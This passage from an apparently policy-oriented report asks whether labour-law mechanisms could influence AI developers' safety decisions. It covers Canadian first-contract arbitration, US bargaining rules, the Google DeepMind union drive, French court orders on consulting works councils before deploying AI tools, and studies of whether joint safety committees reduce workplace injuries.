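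More than a third of the employers in the survey used tactics such as stalling, surface bargaining or playing groups of workers against each other. With other factors held constant, surface bargaining only slightly reduced the chance of a contract. Firing union activists had no statistically significant effect, although Cooke had found a large one. With only 20 failures among 100 cases, the survey could easily have missed a real effect, and Bronfenbrenner called the work exploratory. All her respondents were union negotiators, who may have seen bad faith where an employer saw a firm position.

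The union's actions outside the talks seemed to matter more. Unions that used most of a list of campaign tactics, such as regular newsletters, workplace protests and community pressure, got contracts 88% of the time, compared with rates as low as 50% for those that used only one or two. She concluded that what happens at the bargaining table "may be the least important part" of the process.

Even successful talks take a long time. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes a Bloomberg Law analysis that found 553 first contracts from 2005 to 2025 took an average of 461 days. That average leaves out workplaces that never got a contract, so it doesn't cover all first negotiations. It also doesn't measure stalling, because even two willing sides need months to write a first contract. Whatever its cause, the delay matters because workers can't petition to remove a new union during its first year,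 and the average first contract arrives about three months after that protection ends.

None of these figures measures how often employers break the duty. An employer can bargain in good faith without reaching a contract, and may sign one only because of a strike. The figures also can't measure how much the duty achieves, because nobody has a comparison group of similar employers that were free to ignore their unions. Nor do contracts measure safety. About 83% of the first contracts in Bronfenbrenner's survey had language on health and safety, but she had no data on conditions before the union arrived. There is separate evidence on whether consulting workers reduces injuries.

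Cooke proposed several reforms but admitted that none would directly stop an employer from bargaining with no intention of reaching an agreement. He hoped that faster rulings and an end to illegal firings would strengthen unions enough to make employers bargain seriously. He opposed a plan to make employers compensate workers for lost bargaining because it assumed that the two sides would eventually sign a contract. Cooke argued that unless the government was willing to dictate terms for workers who never got a contract, an employer could avoid paying by never signing, so the penalty would give employers another reason not to reach an agreement.

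### Letting a third party set the terms

Many Canadian provinces have closed that loophole with *first-contract arbitration*. If a new union and an employer can't agree on their first contract, an arbitrator may impose one. Broadly, a "fault" scheme allows this when one side has bargained badly, while an "automatic" scheme doesn't require proof of misconduct. A third type combines mediation with arbitration. Under the automatic type, nobody has to decide what the employer was thinking, the question that occupied the Board and the courts for years in the hospital case.

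*A Quantitative Assessment of the Effect of First Contract Arbitration* (Weinberg, 2015) compared nine provinces over four decades. Provinces with a first contract arbitration law had 20% to 37% fewer decertifications, in which workers remove their union, than those without one. The automatic and fault types of the law had the most robust effect, and the mediation type may have had the largest.

Unions and employers rarely apply for arbitration, so Weinberg counted decertifications across whole provinces instead of following only the cases that reached an arbitrator. If the law works mainly by deterrence, most of its effect will be in talks where nobody applied. An employer that expects an arbitrator to impose terms has a reason to settle while it can still influence them.

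Critics of first-contract arbitration argue that a relationship built on an imposed contract won't last. The study's finding of fewer decertifications is some evidence against this, but provinces that pass such laws may be friendlier to unions in other ways. Decertification is also an indirect measure, since a union can survive without winning much. The study doesn't show that contracts were better or that employers became more open to persuasion.

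The United States has no equivalent for private employers. The Employee Free Choice Act would have introduced one, but it failed in the Senate in 2009. A newer proposal, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, would send stalled talks to mediation and then to binding arbitration, but Barnes & Thornburg thinks it is unlikely to pass.

The Canadian model would be harder to copy for AI safety than for wages. An arbitrator setting wages can look at what similar firms pay, but one deciding how long a developer should test for biological risks would find few comparable firms and little agreement on how much testing is enough. Still, the arbitrator wouldn't have to be very good for the threat of arbitration to work. A developer might agree to eight days of testing because it feared the arbitrator would choose fifteen.

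### Would a model's danger to the public count?

American employers have to bargain only over *mandatory subjects*, meaning wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. Either side may raise other lawful topics, but neither may hold up an agreement by insisting on them. In 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the National Labor Relations Board that Borg-Warner had broken its duty to bargain by insisting on two clauses outside the mandatory subjects. One would have required workers to vote on the company's last offer.

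The Board counts "safety practices" as a mandatory subject of bargaining. The phrase appears in a list of employment terms, alongside vacation and insurance, so it most naturally means the safety of people at work. Employers can also change the "scope and direction" of the business without bargaining over the decision, though they must bargain over its effects on staff. A decision to release an AI model looks much more like a choice about the business than a working condition.

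Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a commentator's essay from November 2026, predicts that AI companies would not have to bargain over the risk of a catastrophe just because it would affect their researchers' working conditions too. On its reading, a general disaster counts only if it would harm working conditions more than it would harm everything else. The essay isn't a legal authority, but its conclusion fits the wording of the Act. If harm to everyone were enough, companies would have to bargain over almost any decision about pollution or product safety.

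Some safety issues do overlap with working conditions, however. The essay mentions protection for whistleblowers, auditing requirements and the staffing of safety teams. It also points out that AI systems able to improve themselves would threaten researchers' jobs. Applied to the company that wants to release a model after two days of testing, the rules would probably give results like these, although a court could disagree about any of them:

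| Issue | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Testers handle dangerous biological materials | Mandatory, as a safety practice at work |
| The early launch means weekend shifts | Mandatory, as an effect on hours |
| Managers discipline staff who report a flaw | Mandatory, as a matter of discipline |
| The safety team has too few people | Arguable, and stronger if staff complain of overwork |
| Two days of testing are too few to protect the public | Management's decision, though its effects on staff are open to bargaining |

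The staff could still use the mandatory subjects to affect the decision indirectly. A union that won strict limits on weekend work might make a rushed launch expensive. But the union would have to argue about shifts when its real concern was biological weapons, and the company could solve the scheduling problem by hiring more people.

Many of the people who know most about a model may also fall outside the duty. The Act covers professional employees, which would include most researchers, but excludes supervisors. Someone who uses independent judgment to assign or direct other employees' work can count as a supervisor, and quite a few senior researchers may do this.

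Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI researchers need the duty. Two or more employees who act together over working conditions have some legal protection even without a recognised union. Skilled researchers are also so hard to replace that a company might negotiate with them over anything they threatened to strike about. If so, their bargaining power would come mostly from the labour market rather than the statute. That power would protect the public only when researchers shared the public's interests, and a company that came to depend on AI for its research would have less to fear from a strike.

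### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The closest real case of staff seeking to bargain over what an AI developer's models do is at Google DeepMind in London, under British law. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98% to seek recognition. The bid covered around 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026), and most of them had not taken part in a ballot of their own. The union's demands included an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Staff also wanted Google to restore an old promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and some considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military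 tech*.

Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's mediation service. The formal request covered only pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope.

By 1 December a formal vote among 1,200 staff was approaching. Employees told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that, in the company's legal view, they could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they worked on. This account comes from union supporters, two of them anonymous. If it is accurate, Google is disputing what the talks can cover before they begin. Its position may be a technical evasion, a correct reading of the law, or a correct reading held because it is convenient.

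The drive has so far produced no bargaining over safety, and its aims concern military use more than the catastrophic accidents or misuse that frontier AI laws address. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher, resigned over the company's military contracts and published an employment agreement that banned staff for life from disparaging it. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses. Staff who can criticise the company in public would be a useful check on its safety claims, but the pressure for this change came from a resignation and bad publicity, and DeepMind is not yet under a duty to bargain.

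Workers who use AI have got further in bargaining over it than those who build it. A union of 8,400 IT staff at the University of California has a contract that lets it bargain over how the university deploys AI, according to *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* by Belasco (2026), a union member. Deployment can change the staff's own jobs, so it is much easier to treat as a working condition than the release of a model to outside users.

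## Consulting before the decision: French court orders on workplace AI

In France, an employer must consult its works council before it introduces new technology. If the employer doesn't, a judge can suspend use of the technology until it does. Between February 2025 and May 2026, French courts issued at least six rulings on how this duty applies to AI tools.

The rule is mostly about when a company consults. A company that has already decided will tend to defend its plan, as Tetlock's committed participants did. It may also have bought licences and trained its staff, so even a good objection would be expensive to accept. Timing is also easier to judge than good faith, because a court can compare the date of a consultation with the date staff started using a tool.

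### The duty and the power to suspend

The duty applies to companies with at least 50 employees. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), a ruling by a court just outside Paris, quotes the relevant parts of the labour code. The employer must consult the council on introducing new technologies and on any important change to working conditions or to health and safety. It must give the council enough time and precise written information, and afterwards explain what it did with the council's opinion. The opinion isn't binding, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

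The council can also appoint an outside expert for some projects. An article on the legal site Mondaq warns employers that consultation may delay a tool by a month, or two if the council appoints an expert.

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) gives a test for when an employer has made a decision. The employer must consult before its leadership commits the company to anything definite enough to affect how the company runs. A commitment counts even if the details are still open, as long as discussing them later couldn't reopen the main question. When a project involves several decisions, the employer must consult before each one. By this standard, an AI company that had fixed a launch date but not yet chosen its filters would already be too late to consult on the launch, since discussing the filters wouldn't reopen that decision.

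If an employer bypasses its works council, the council can go to an emergency judge, who can order the consultation and suspend the tool in the meantime. An employer that deploys first may therefore have to take a tool away from people who have come to rely on it, whereas consulting while it is still comparing products may cause no delay.

### When a pilot counts as deployment

The court in Nanterre decided the first of the six cases on 14 February 2025. According to the law firm CMS's commentary, *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a company told its council in January 2024 that it planned to deploy several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation, and the company replied that it only had to inform the council. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the council went back to court, complaining that the company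 had put the tools into use without waiting for the council's opinion.

The company said it was only testing the tools. But everyone who reported to its chief operating officer had access to one tool, and all the communications staff had received training in another. The judge called this pilot phase a first implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. The order came 13 months after the company first presented the project.

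A lawyer's analysis in Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a labour-law weekly, finds the same distinction in a Paris order from January 2024. An employer was testing a platform on which staff recorded how long each task took, so that it could compare their times with a standard. The judge accepted that an employer can run an experiment before consulting, provided it is still deciding. This employer had already decided to introduce a new system, so its trial was part of carrying out that decision.

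### What counts as new, and what counts as important

Infopro Digital, a publisher of trade magazines, made a different argument. Its staff were using ChatGPT and other generative AI tools, but two of its subsidiaries refused to consult their councils. According to SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by the staff representatives, management told the councils that generative AI was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work. On 15 July 2025 the court in Créteil held that AI was a new technology and that this was "not seriously contestable". It suspended the subsidiaries' generative AI tools until they had consulted their councils. If the staff's account is accurate, management's argument was almost purely a technical evasion of the duty to consult.

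The Paris order of 2 September 2025 concerned two tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions, and the judge treated them differently. MedIAGen gave staff secure access to commercial AI models and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the company planned to offer it to everyone. France Télévisions argued that use was voluntary and that staff were already visiting public AI sites from their work computers.

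The judge compared the current labour code with the version in force until 2018, which had required consultation only on an "important project" to introduce new technology. The current text no longer uses those words for new technology. She concluded that consultation is now required if a tool is likely to affect workers, even if the tool is not important. France Télévisions had never consulted the council about MedIAGen, so she suspended its deployment.

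The other tool, Raiponse, was a chatbot that answered questions about human resources. The council had given its opinion on the first version in 2022. The second version ran on a large language model instead of older language software, but the judge found that it mainly added topics and documents, and she didn't require a new consultation. A safety rule for AI developers would need to treat a change of model differently, because developers often put a new model behind a product that otherwise looks the same, and most of the risk may come from the new model.

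In the Nanterre case of 29 January 2026, CS Group, an IT company, wanted to replace a program in which staff listed their skills and generated CVs. The judge agreed with the company that the old program had also used AI, and found that the new programs did not do substantially more. But the judge still ordered a consultation because of the effects on working conditions. Only two business units had used the old program, while the whole company would use the new ones. Managers had also told the council that adoption would be "inevitable", and planned to use the data in annual reviews.

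CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that a tool's effects now matter more than its novelty. CMS, which writes mainly for employers, also complains that emergency judges side too readily with councils and that some of their reasoning is legally debatable.

On 10 February 2026, however, an employer won in Paris. It was offering staff a four-month voluntary trial of Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365. The council appointed an expert because it considered the trial an important change to working conditions. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the judge disagreed for two reasons. The company was still experimenting and had not yet decided to deploy the tool. The effect on work also seemed very limited, because the trial wasn't aimed at particular tasks or jobs, and the council's fears about deskilling and heavier workloads were hypothetical.

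The council might have done better to argue that Copilot was new technology, since that ground doesn't contain the word "important". CMS thinks the council would have lost anyway, because the judge found no identifiable effect on workers. That isn't certain, because five months earlier the same court had ordered a consultation on MedIAGen while accepting that its exact effects were still unknown.

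The Paris Court of Appeal took the broader view on 21 May 2026. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere and some employees have already used AI tools on their own initiative. The law firm doesn't name the employer, a specialist media company with an in-house editorial assistant, but the facts match the Infopro dispute.

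These rulings leave employers a fairly clear way to delay consulting, by keeping a trial short, small and voluntary. The delay can be legitimate, since an employer that has tried a tool can tell its council more about it. But the trial also gives managers time to become attached to the tool.

The penalties for disobeying the emergency orders were small.

| Order | What the judge suspended | Daily penalty | Damages |
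|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | The AI applications under consultation | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI tools at two subsidiaries | €1,000 | €5,000 to each council |
| Paris, September 2025 | MedIAGen | €1,500 | None |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Both skills programs | €500 | None |
| Paris, February 2026 | Nothing | None | None |

CS Group would have owed €90,000 if it had defied both orders, to consult and to suspend, for the full 90 days that the penalties could run. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's stricter AI duties, takes in about that much every two hours. For a large AI developer, then, the suspension would matter far more than the penalty, but only if the developer obeyed it.

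### What employers did after the suspensions

The aftermath is clearest at Infopro, though most of the account comes from staff representatives, who were a party to the dispute. SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025) describes what followed the Créteil order. Management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi, and not until the end of August. The consultation began in late September. The councils' experts spent two months on their reports and found management's plan largely incomplete and the staff untrained. Both councils gave negative opinions. Management rejected a charter on the use of AI and regular further consultations, and agreed only to a training plan. By 9 December it had switched both tools back on.

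The order therefore delayed two tools by a little over three months and led to some training, which the representatives expected to be inadequate. The staff also gained two detailed reports on how the company used AI. If the appeal ruling concerns Infopro, it came five months after the tools returned.

In May 2026 Infopro announced that it would cut all 19 of its sub-editors, the journalists who check and correct articles before publication, and replace them with five new editors working with AI. SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge* (2026) points out that the company justified the cuts by "technological change", although it had earlier denied that AI was new. *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage* (Bouvines, 2026), a union-side account, reports that the company opened the formal redundancy process before it had finished testing the AI tool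 or even demonstrated it. The duty to consult is meant to prevent this order of events.

This time the regional labour authority intervened during the consultation. In July it told management to hand over information that the experts had lacked for nine weeks, including details of how the work would be shared out after the cuts, according to SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026). Management then postponed the meeting at which one of the councils was due to give its opinion.

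On 15 September the court in Créteil suspended the part of the plan that covered eight sub-editors at one subsidiary, Gisi. The company estimated that AI could do 70% of a sub-editor's work, according to AFP's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*. But the council argued that the company had never simulated the new arrangement, and used an expert's report to show a risk of overwork. The judge ordered tests in real working conditions, including complete trial issues of the magazines, to check how much of the work the tool could take over. The penalty for disobeying is €8,000 a day for three months, according to Paquette (2026) in *LSA, l’Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l’IA*. Gisi's president told AFP that the company would continue testing and produce full issues, though it might appeal.

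If Gisi runs those tests, that will be a more useful change in practice than the training plan. But the judge based the suspension on the risk to employees' health. The duty to consult may have helped by giving the council an expert, but the judge demanded better evidence because of a different legal duty.

The orders against France Télévisions, CS Group and the employer in the first Nanterre case prove delay but not substantive change. A judge issues such an order before the consultation has taken place, so it can't show whether the employer later changed the tool, dropped it or deployed it as planned. Court cases are also a poor guide to how often the duty works, because nobody has a reason to sue an employer that consults early and changes its plans.

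### What would carry over to AI developers

All these employers were using AI rather than developing it. The disputes were about workloads, skills and jobs, not about whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Developers would probably use the argument about pilots too if a law made them consult before a release. A developer could call its launch a "preview" while a million people used the model. The French test would at least give a court sensible questions to ask, such as whether the developer had already decided to launch and how many people had access.

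French law might allow a works council at an AI developer to demand a consultation on a release. The labour code covers a company's "general running" as well as working conditions, which is broader than the American list of wages, hours and terms of employment. But CMS argues that a council has a right to consultation only on projects that affect the workforce, and a court that agreed would probably reject the claim. If the council won, a company three weeks from launch might have to wait a month or two. In that time it could choose to repeat its two days of testing in several more languages.

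## Whether consulting workers reduces injuries

A duty to consult should be more likely to work in a factory than in most other places, because the workers consulted about safety are also the people who get hurt. They often know about a loose guard or a blocked exit before managers do, and they have a strong reason to report it. Many countries therefore require or encourage joint safety committees, in which workers and managers meet regularly to discuss hazards. The main studies of these committees cover factories, hospitals and similar workplaces, but not AI developers. An AI developer's staff may know a model's flaws, but they would rarely be the main victims of a bad release.

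### A halving that did not hold up

In 1990 a national survey of British workplaces recorded how many serious injuries each workplace had and how it managed health and safety. It was the first national dataset in any country to combine the two, according to Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) sorted 432 private manufacturing plants from the survey into eight groups, according to whether a plant had a committee, what the committee covered and how many of its worker members the unions had chosen. In the last group, managers dealt with safety without consulting anyone.

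They estimated that this last group had 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees, after allowing for differences in size, industry, region and workforce. Plants with a safety committee whose worker members were all union appointees had 5.7 fewer. Plants whose committees had no union appointees had 4.9 fewer, and the economists used this result to argue that the law should require committees in non-union workplaces too.

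British officials cited the study for years. A government strategy published in 2000 used it to say that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had over 50% fewer injuries than those with no consultation. In 2003 the Health and Safety Commission misread the study when it said that organisations with union safety committees had injury rates 50% below average. The injury rate was halved only in comparison with the 67 plants where managers consulted nobody. Plants with all-union committees had a rate of 4.9 (10.6 minus 5.7), about 8% below the manufacturing average of 5.3.

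Officials also used the study to support a weaker duty. In a 1995 cost-benefit analysis, they claimed that having a worker representative but no committee cut injuries by 33%, and assumed that talking to employees individually would work about as well. The study's estimate for representatives without committees was not statistically significant, and the study had no data on individual consultation. Regulations made in 1996 nevertheless let employers meet their duty by consulting employees directly.

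Nichols and colleagues tried to reproduce the result using data on 436 plants from the same survey. The table compares their estimates with the originals for plants that had a committee only for health and safety and plants where managers decided alone.

| Who dealt with safety | Original estimate, injuries per 1,000 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Committee, unions chose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
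| Committee, unions chose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, unions chose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

In the replication, injury rates under each of the three committee types did not differ significantly from those where managers decided alone. The original model had 42 variables for only 432 plants, so some of its estimates depended on a handful of cases. The published article also didn't fully explain how plants were sorted into groups, and small differences in the sorting changed the results. For example, the estimated injury rate for timber and furniture makers fell from 27.5 to 12.

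To get more stable estimates, Nichols and colleagues simplified their model by merging all forms of joint arrangement into one group and the 19 industries into three. The estimated rates were 3.4 injuries per 1,000 where managers decided alone and 2.9 where there was a joint arrangement. If joint arrangements made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. In a similar survey from 1998, which used a broader definition of injury, the gap was 0.7 on a base of 16.3, and chance could easily explain it.

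Comparisons like these may also understate how much committees reduce injuries, because workers in dangerous plants may be more likely to join a union or ask for a committee, and in 1990 only unionised workplaces had a legal right to one. The researchers tried to correct for this in the 1998 data and found a large, significant difference, with 26 injuries per 1,000 under joint arrangements and 36 without them. But the correction used average pay as its extra variable, which works only if pay has no separate connection with injuries, and that seems doubtful. Both figures are also far above the 16 per 1,000 that the survey found in manufacturing as a whole.

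Nichols and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports only the general claim that employers shouldn't leave safety to managers alone. Even that claim may be slightly too strong, since only one of their three simplified models gave a significant result. They also describe Fenn and Ashby's all-industry study of the 1998 survey, which linked unions and joint arrangements to more reported injuries and illnesses. Those workplaces may have been more dangerous, or their workers may have been more willing to report.

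### Committees that exist mainly on paper

Since 1994 Pennsylvania has given firms a 5% discount on their workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified joint safety committee. The scheme encourages consultation but doesn't require it. To qualify, a committee must have been running for six full months, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *Certified Safety Committee Information*.

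*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) compared changes in injury rates at participating firms with changes at non-participants that had seemed about equally likely to join. Comparing participants with all other firms would have been misleading, because larger firms and those with higher injury rates were more likely to join. Injuries fell no faster at the participating firms.

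One possible reason is that many firms, according to state audits, were not doing what certification required, including training their committee members. Injuries did fall at the firms that provided the training. In a 2008 version of the study, Liu and colleagues thought it likely that the programme prevents injuries when firms carry it out, but that too few firms did so to affect the overall result.

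This is plausible, but comparing firms that complied with firms that didn't gives weaker evidence than the matched comparison, because a firm that trains its committee probably takes other safety measures too. Looking at changes in injury rates removes any advantage that such a firm always had. It doesn't remove the effect of other changes made at the same time, for example if a new plant manager sent the committee on a course and also replaced the old machines.

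More recent insurance data are no more encouraging. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) covers policies from 2006 to 2022. Employers with certified safety committees received an average discount of 5%, but their claims warranted a 2% surcharge relative to other employers. By 2022 the warranted surcharge was 4%. The standard premiums in this calculation already reflect many employers' past claims, so riskier firms joining the program probably doesn't fully explain the gap. But the Bureau had no matched comparison group, and it measured the cost of claims, which a committee could raise just by encouraging injured workers to claim.

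*The Impact of Health and Safety Committees*, by Boden, Hall and colleagues, is useful because it did not rely on workers' own injury reports. It compared large Massachusetts manufacturers' answers to a 1981 survey with federal safety inspectors' records. Among 74 unionised firms, those with a joint committee had about as many complaints and serious violations as those without one. Because inspectors vary and fewer than half of the firms replied to the survey, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

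The researchers then interviewed 41 managers and union members who sat on the committees at 13 of the firms, and 94% said their committee had improved health and safety. Some may well have been right, but people who sit on a committee tend to think it does some good.

### An experiment in Bangladesh

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers. The government then made safety committees compulsory in factories with 50 or more workers, but did little to enforce the law. Factory owners resisted the committees because they saw them as a step towards collective bargaining. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 clothing companies that had promised to make their suppliers follow the law. She randomly chose about half of 84 factories to face enforcement first, so that the comparison between factories would not be biased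 by better firms being more likely to consult, as they may be when consulting is a choice.

All 84 factories already had a committee, at least on paper, so the experiment tested the effect of making existing committees do their job. Two worker members and two managers from each committee received two days of training. The committee then had to draw up a schedule of legally required activities, such as risk assessments, and send the buyers' organisation evidence of each one soon after completing it. This close monitoring lasted six months. A factory that kept failing to comply could lose all 29 companies as customers. The threat was credible because the organisation suspended 179 factories over its lifetime for breaking its various safety rules.

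The committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. Boudreau expected the committees to also encourage workers to report injuries, so she chose three measures that reporting would affect to different degrees.

| Measure | How much reporting could affect it | Result a few months into enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Index of safety conditions and awareness, including checks by trained assessors | Little | Improved by 0.16 standard deviations |
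| Visits to the factory's medical clinic | Somewhat | Fell by 15% to 16% |
| Injuries in the register kept for the government | A lot | Rose slightly, mostly minor injuries |

Two of the three measures suggest that the committees made factories a little safer, but a researcher who had only the third, the official registers, might have concluded that they made factories more dangerous. An improvement of 0.16 standard deviations would move a typical factory up about six places in a ranking of 100. The clinic figures cover only the 62 factories with usable logs and include ordinary illness as well as injuries.

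The safety benefit may not have lasted. About ten months after the start, when the close monitoring had ended, the factories still scored higher on the safety index, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The committees were still complying better with the law.

The improvement seems to have come from better information. Meeting minutes became longer and included more about what the factory should do, and workers appeared to raise more safety concerns, although that estimate was imprecise. Boudreau found little evidence that workers had gained bargaining power. This fits Freeman and Lazear's idea that consultation helps when workers know something that managers don't. Consultation also didn't cost the factories much, since wages and employment held steady and productivity did not measurably fall.

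Nearly all the gains were at factories that already had better management practices. Badly managed factories didn't become safer, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. An AI developer with a disorganised safety team might similarly hold every required meeting but be unable to act on what it heard.

The experiment can't separate the effects of talking from those of the training, the monitoring and the threat of losing customers. It also can't show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza, because no worker died at any of the 84 factories during the study. A committee that gets managers to clear blocked exits could still miss a structural crack in the building.

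### When committees work

Ontario made joint health and safety committees compulsory around the start of the 1980s. In *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees*, Lewchuk, Robb and Walters (1996) used firms' compensation records from 1976 to 1989 to track lost-time accidents, which keep someone off work. Accident rates fell significantly where managers and workers both had some sympathy for running safety jointly, but the law seemed to have little effect where either side resisted.

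Workers find a lost-time accident harder to ignore than a bruise, so this measure is less sensitive to changes in reporting than a count of all injuries. Employers can still discourage claims, and cooperative workplaces might have improved without the law. If the finding is right, it weakens the case for using a duty to consult on reluctant companies, because the duty helped least where managers or workers didn't want it. Enforcement likewise helped least at badly managed factories in Bangladesh, and Short and Toffel's finding about facilities with poor records fits the same pattern.

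The University of British Columbia's *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review* used 31 studies to examine what makes committees effective in different settings. It identified training and information, a suitable mix of members, commitment from senior managers, and a clear, broad mandate with the power to carry it out, possibly set in law. The review found few evidence-based details on how to put these into practice and recommended intervention studies.

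Training has the best support of these. It was the requirement that Liu and colleagues linked to fewer injuries in Pennsylvania, and it was part of the programme in Bangladesh. But relying on what trainees say afterwards can make training look more effective than it is. In *The Design and Evaluation of a Joint Health and Safety Committee Education*, Ostry and Yassi (2004) studied a one-day workshop for committee members in British Columbia's health service. They interviewed 617 of them 7 to 15 months later and asked them to compare their committees before and after the workshop. The share who rated their understanding of the committee's role highly rose from 23% to 73%, and the share who gave high ratings for spotting hazards from 32% to 72%.

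More concrete measures changed much less. The committees still met about ten times a year, about 90% of members still said their committee made recommendations to deal with hazards, and the share who knew their facility's injury rate rose only from 63% to 70%. People who have given up a day for a course may also remember the time before it as worse than it was. Still, more than three-quarters of these members did not feel they had understood their role well before the workshop, although the province had required such committees since 1977.

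The evidence on authority is weaker than the review's list suggests. At nine of the 13 Massachusetts firms, at least one person said that the committee could only make recommendations. Boden and colleagues expected workplaces to be safer where committees had more powers. Members of these committees did bring fewer complaints to inspectors, but the inspectors tended to find a larger number of serious violations on routine visits. The comparison covered only 11 firms, so the pattern could easily be chance. It's also possible that dangerous firms give their committees more powers because they need them.

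Workplaces tended to have fewer violations when committee members thought their committee was effective, though this result also fell short of statistical significance. That belief was closely tied to how committed managers seemed, but had no clear link with how often the committee met, how many members it had or whether it used an agenda. Those last three features are attractive to write into a law because an inspector can check them all in an afternoon.

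Workers' support also seems to matter, although it is hard to separate from the strength of their union. In Ontario, resistance from labour cancelled the apparent benefit. Ostry and Yassi also describe a study of Ontario and Quebec by Tuohy and Simard, which found lower injury rates at workplaces whose committees had equal numbers of union and management members. In the simplified British model for 1998, injury rates were about 45% lower in a plant where every full-time manual worker belonged to a union than in a plant where none did, while having a committee or representative made almost no difference. The link between unions and injuries disappeared when Nichols and colleagues used the more detailed set of industries and committee types, so the simplified model is only weak evidence that committees need union support.

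A union can help in ways that don't show up in a committee's rules, such as defending a member who annoys a manager or taking an issue to a regulator if the company ignores it. The equivalent at an AI company might be giving reviewers time to learn how the tests work, the power to order more of them, and protection from losing their jobs for objecting. If staff thought two days was too short to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, they would at least need to understand the tests to explain why, and they would probably need the power and job protection to get anything done about it.

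Legislators who mainly want fewer injuries could also use inspections. A review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or penalty (*At Work 81*). The possibility of an inspection alone was less effective. The evidence for safety committees is much more mixed. The two can work together, though, because a committee has more influence over managers when it knows an inspector will listen.

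### Finland's extra layer of consultation

Finland's experience is helpful because a law created a cut-off that firms had not chosen. From 1991, it gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decisions. Each firm could negotiate the arrangement with its staff, but if they couldn't agree, the workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management body of the firm's choosing.

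In practice, the law let workers speak but gave them very little power. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared firms on either side of the cut-off before and after the law took effect. In a 1992 survey, about 81% of firms with 150 to 199 employees had set up representation or were planning to. Workers' representatives most often sat on the management team, where fewer than 2% of them could vote. One representative told the researchers in a much later interview that "everything comes already decided".

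In the 2024 version of the study, Harju and colleagues compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149. Because they used firms' size before the reform, firms could not affect the comparison by shrinking to avoid the law, and the researchers found no sign that firms tried. Labour productivity rose by about 7% more at the larger firms. That fits the theory that consultation improves the flow of information, but the estimate is imprecise and was not significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes.

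A fall in layoffs did hold up under that test. The share of workers who left for unemployment or other time out of work dropped by about two percentage points a year. Finland was in a deep recession, and representatives said avoiding layoffs was one of their main goals, so they may have persuaded managers to keep some people on. This is weak evidence that consultation can affect decisions even when the people consulted have no vote. Most other measures of job quality barely changed, though workers at the larger firms became slightly more satisfied with their jobs.

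The measure closest to safety was the share of workers who took more than ten working days of sick leave. A works committee is unlikely to have much effect on whether people report absences that long, so this is a fairly good test. The law had no detectable effect on that share. About 7.5% of workers at the larger firms had such an absence in 1990, and the margin of error includes a fall of about a tenth, so the researchers' claim that they can rule out even small improvements seems too strong. After they adjusted for firms that crossed the 150-employee line after 1988, the margin was wide enough to include a fall as large as the one in clinic visits in Bangladesh.

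Finnish law also requires workplaces with at least ten employees to elect a health and safety representative, and in 2009 every surveyed workplace with more than 150 employees had one. The 1991 law therefore added a second channel alongside one that already dealt with safety, and workers may have used the new one mostly to talk about jobs.

AI developers already have safety teams that talk to management, so a new staff council might resemble the Finnish reform more than the Bangladeshi one. If the council improved communication without giving anyone more influence over testing, it might help the company release its next model sooner.

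## What environmental consultation and planning duties changed

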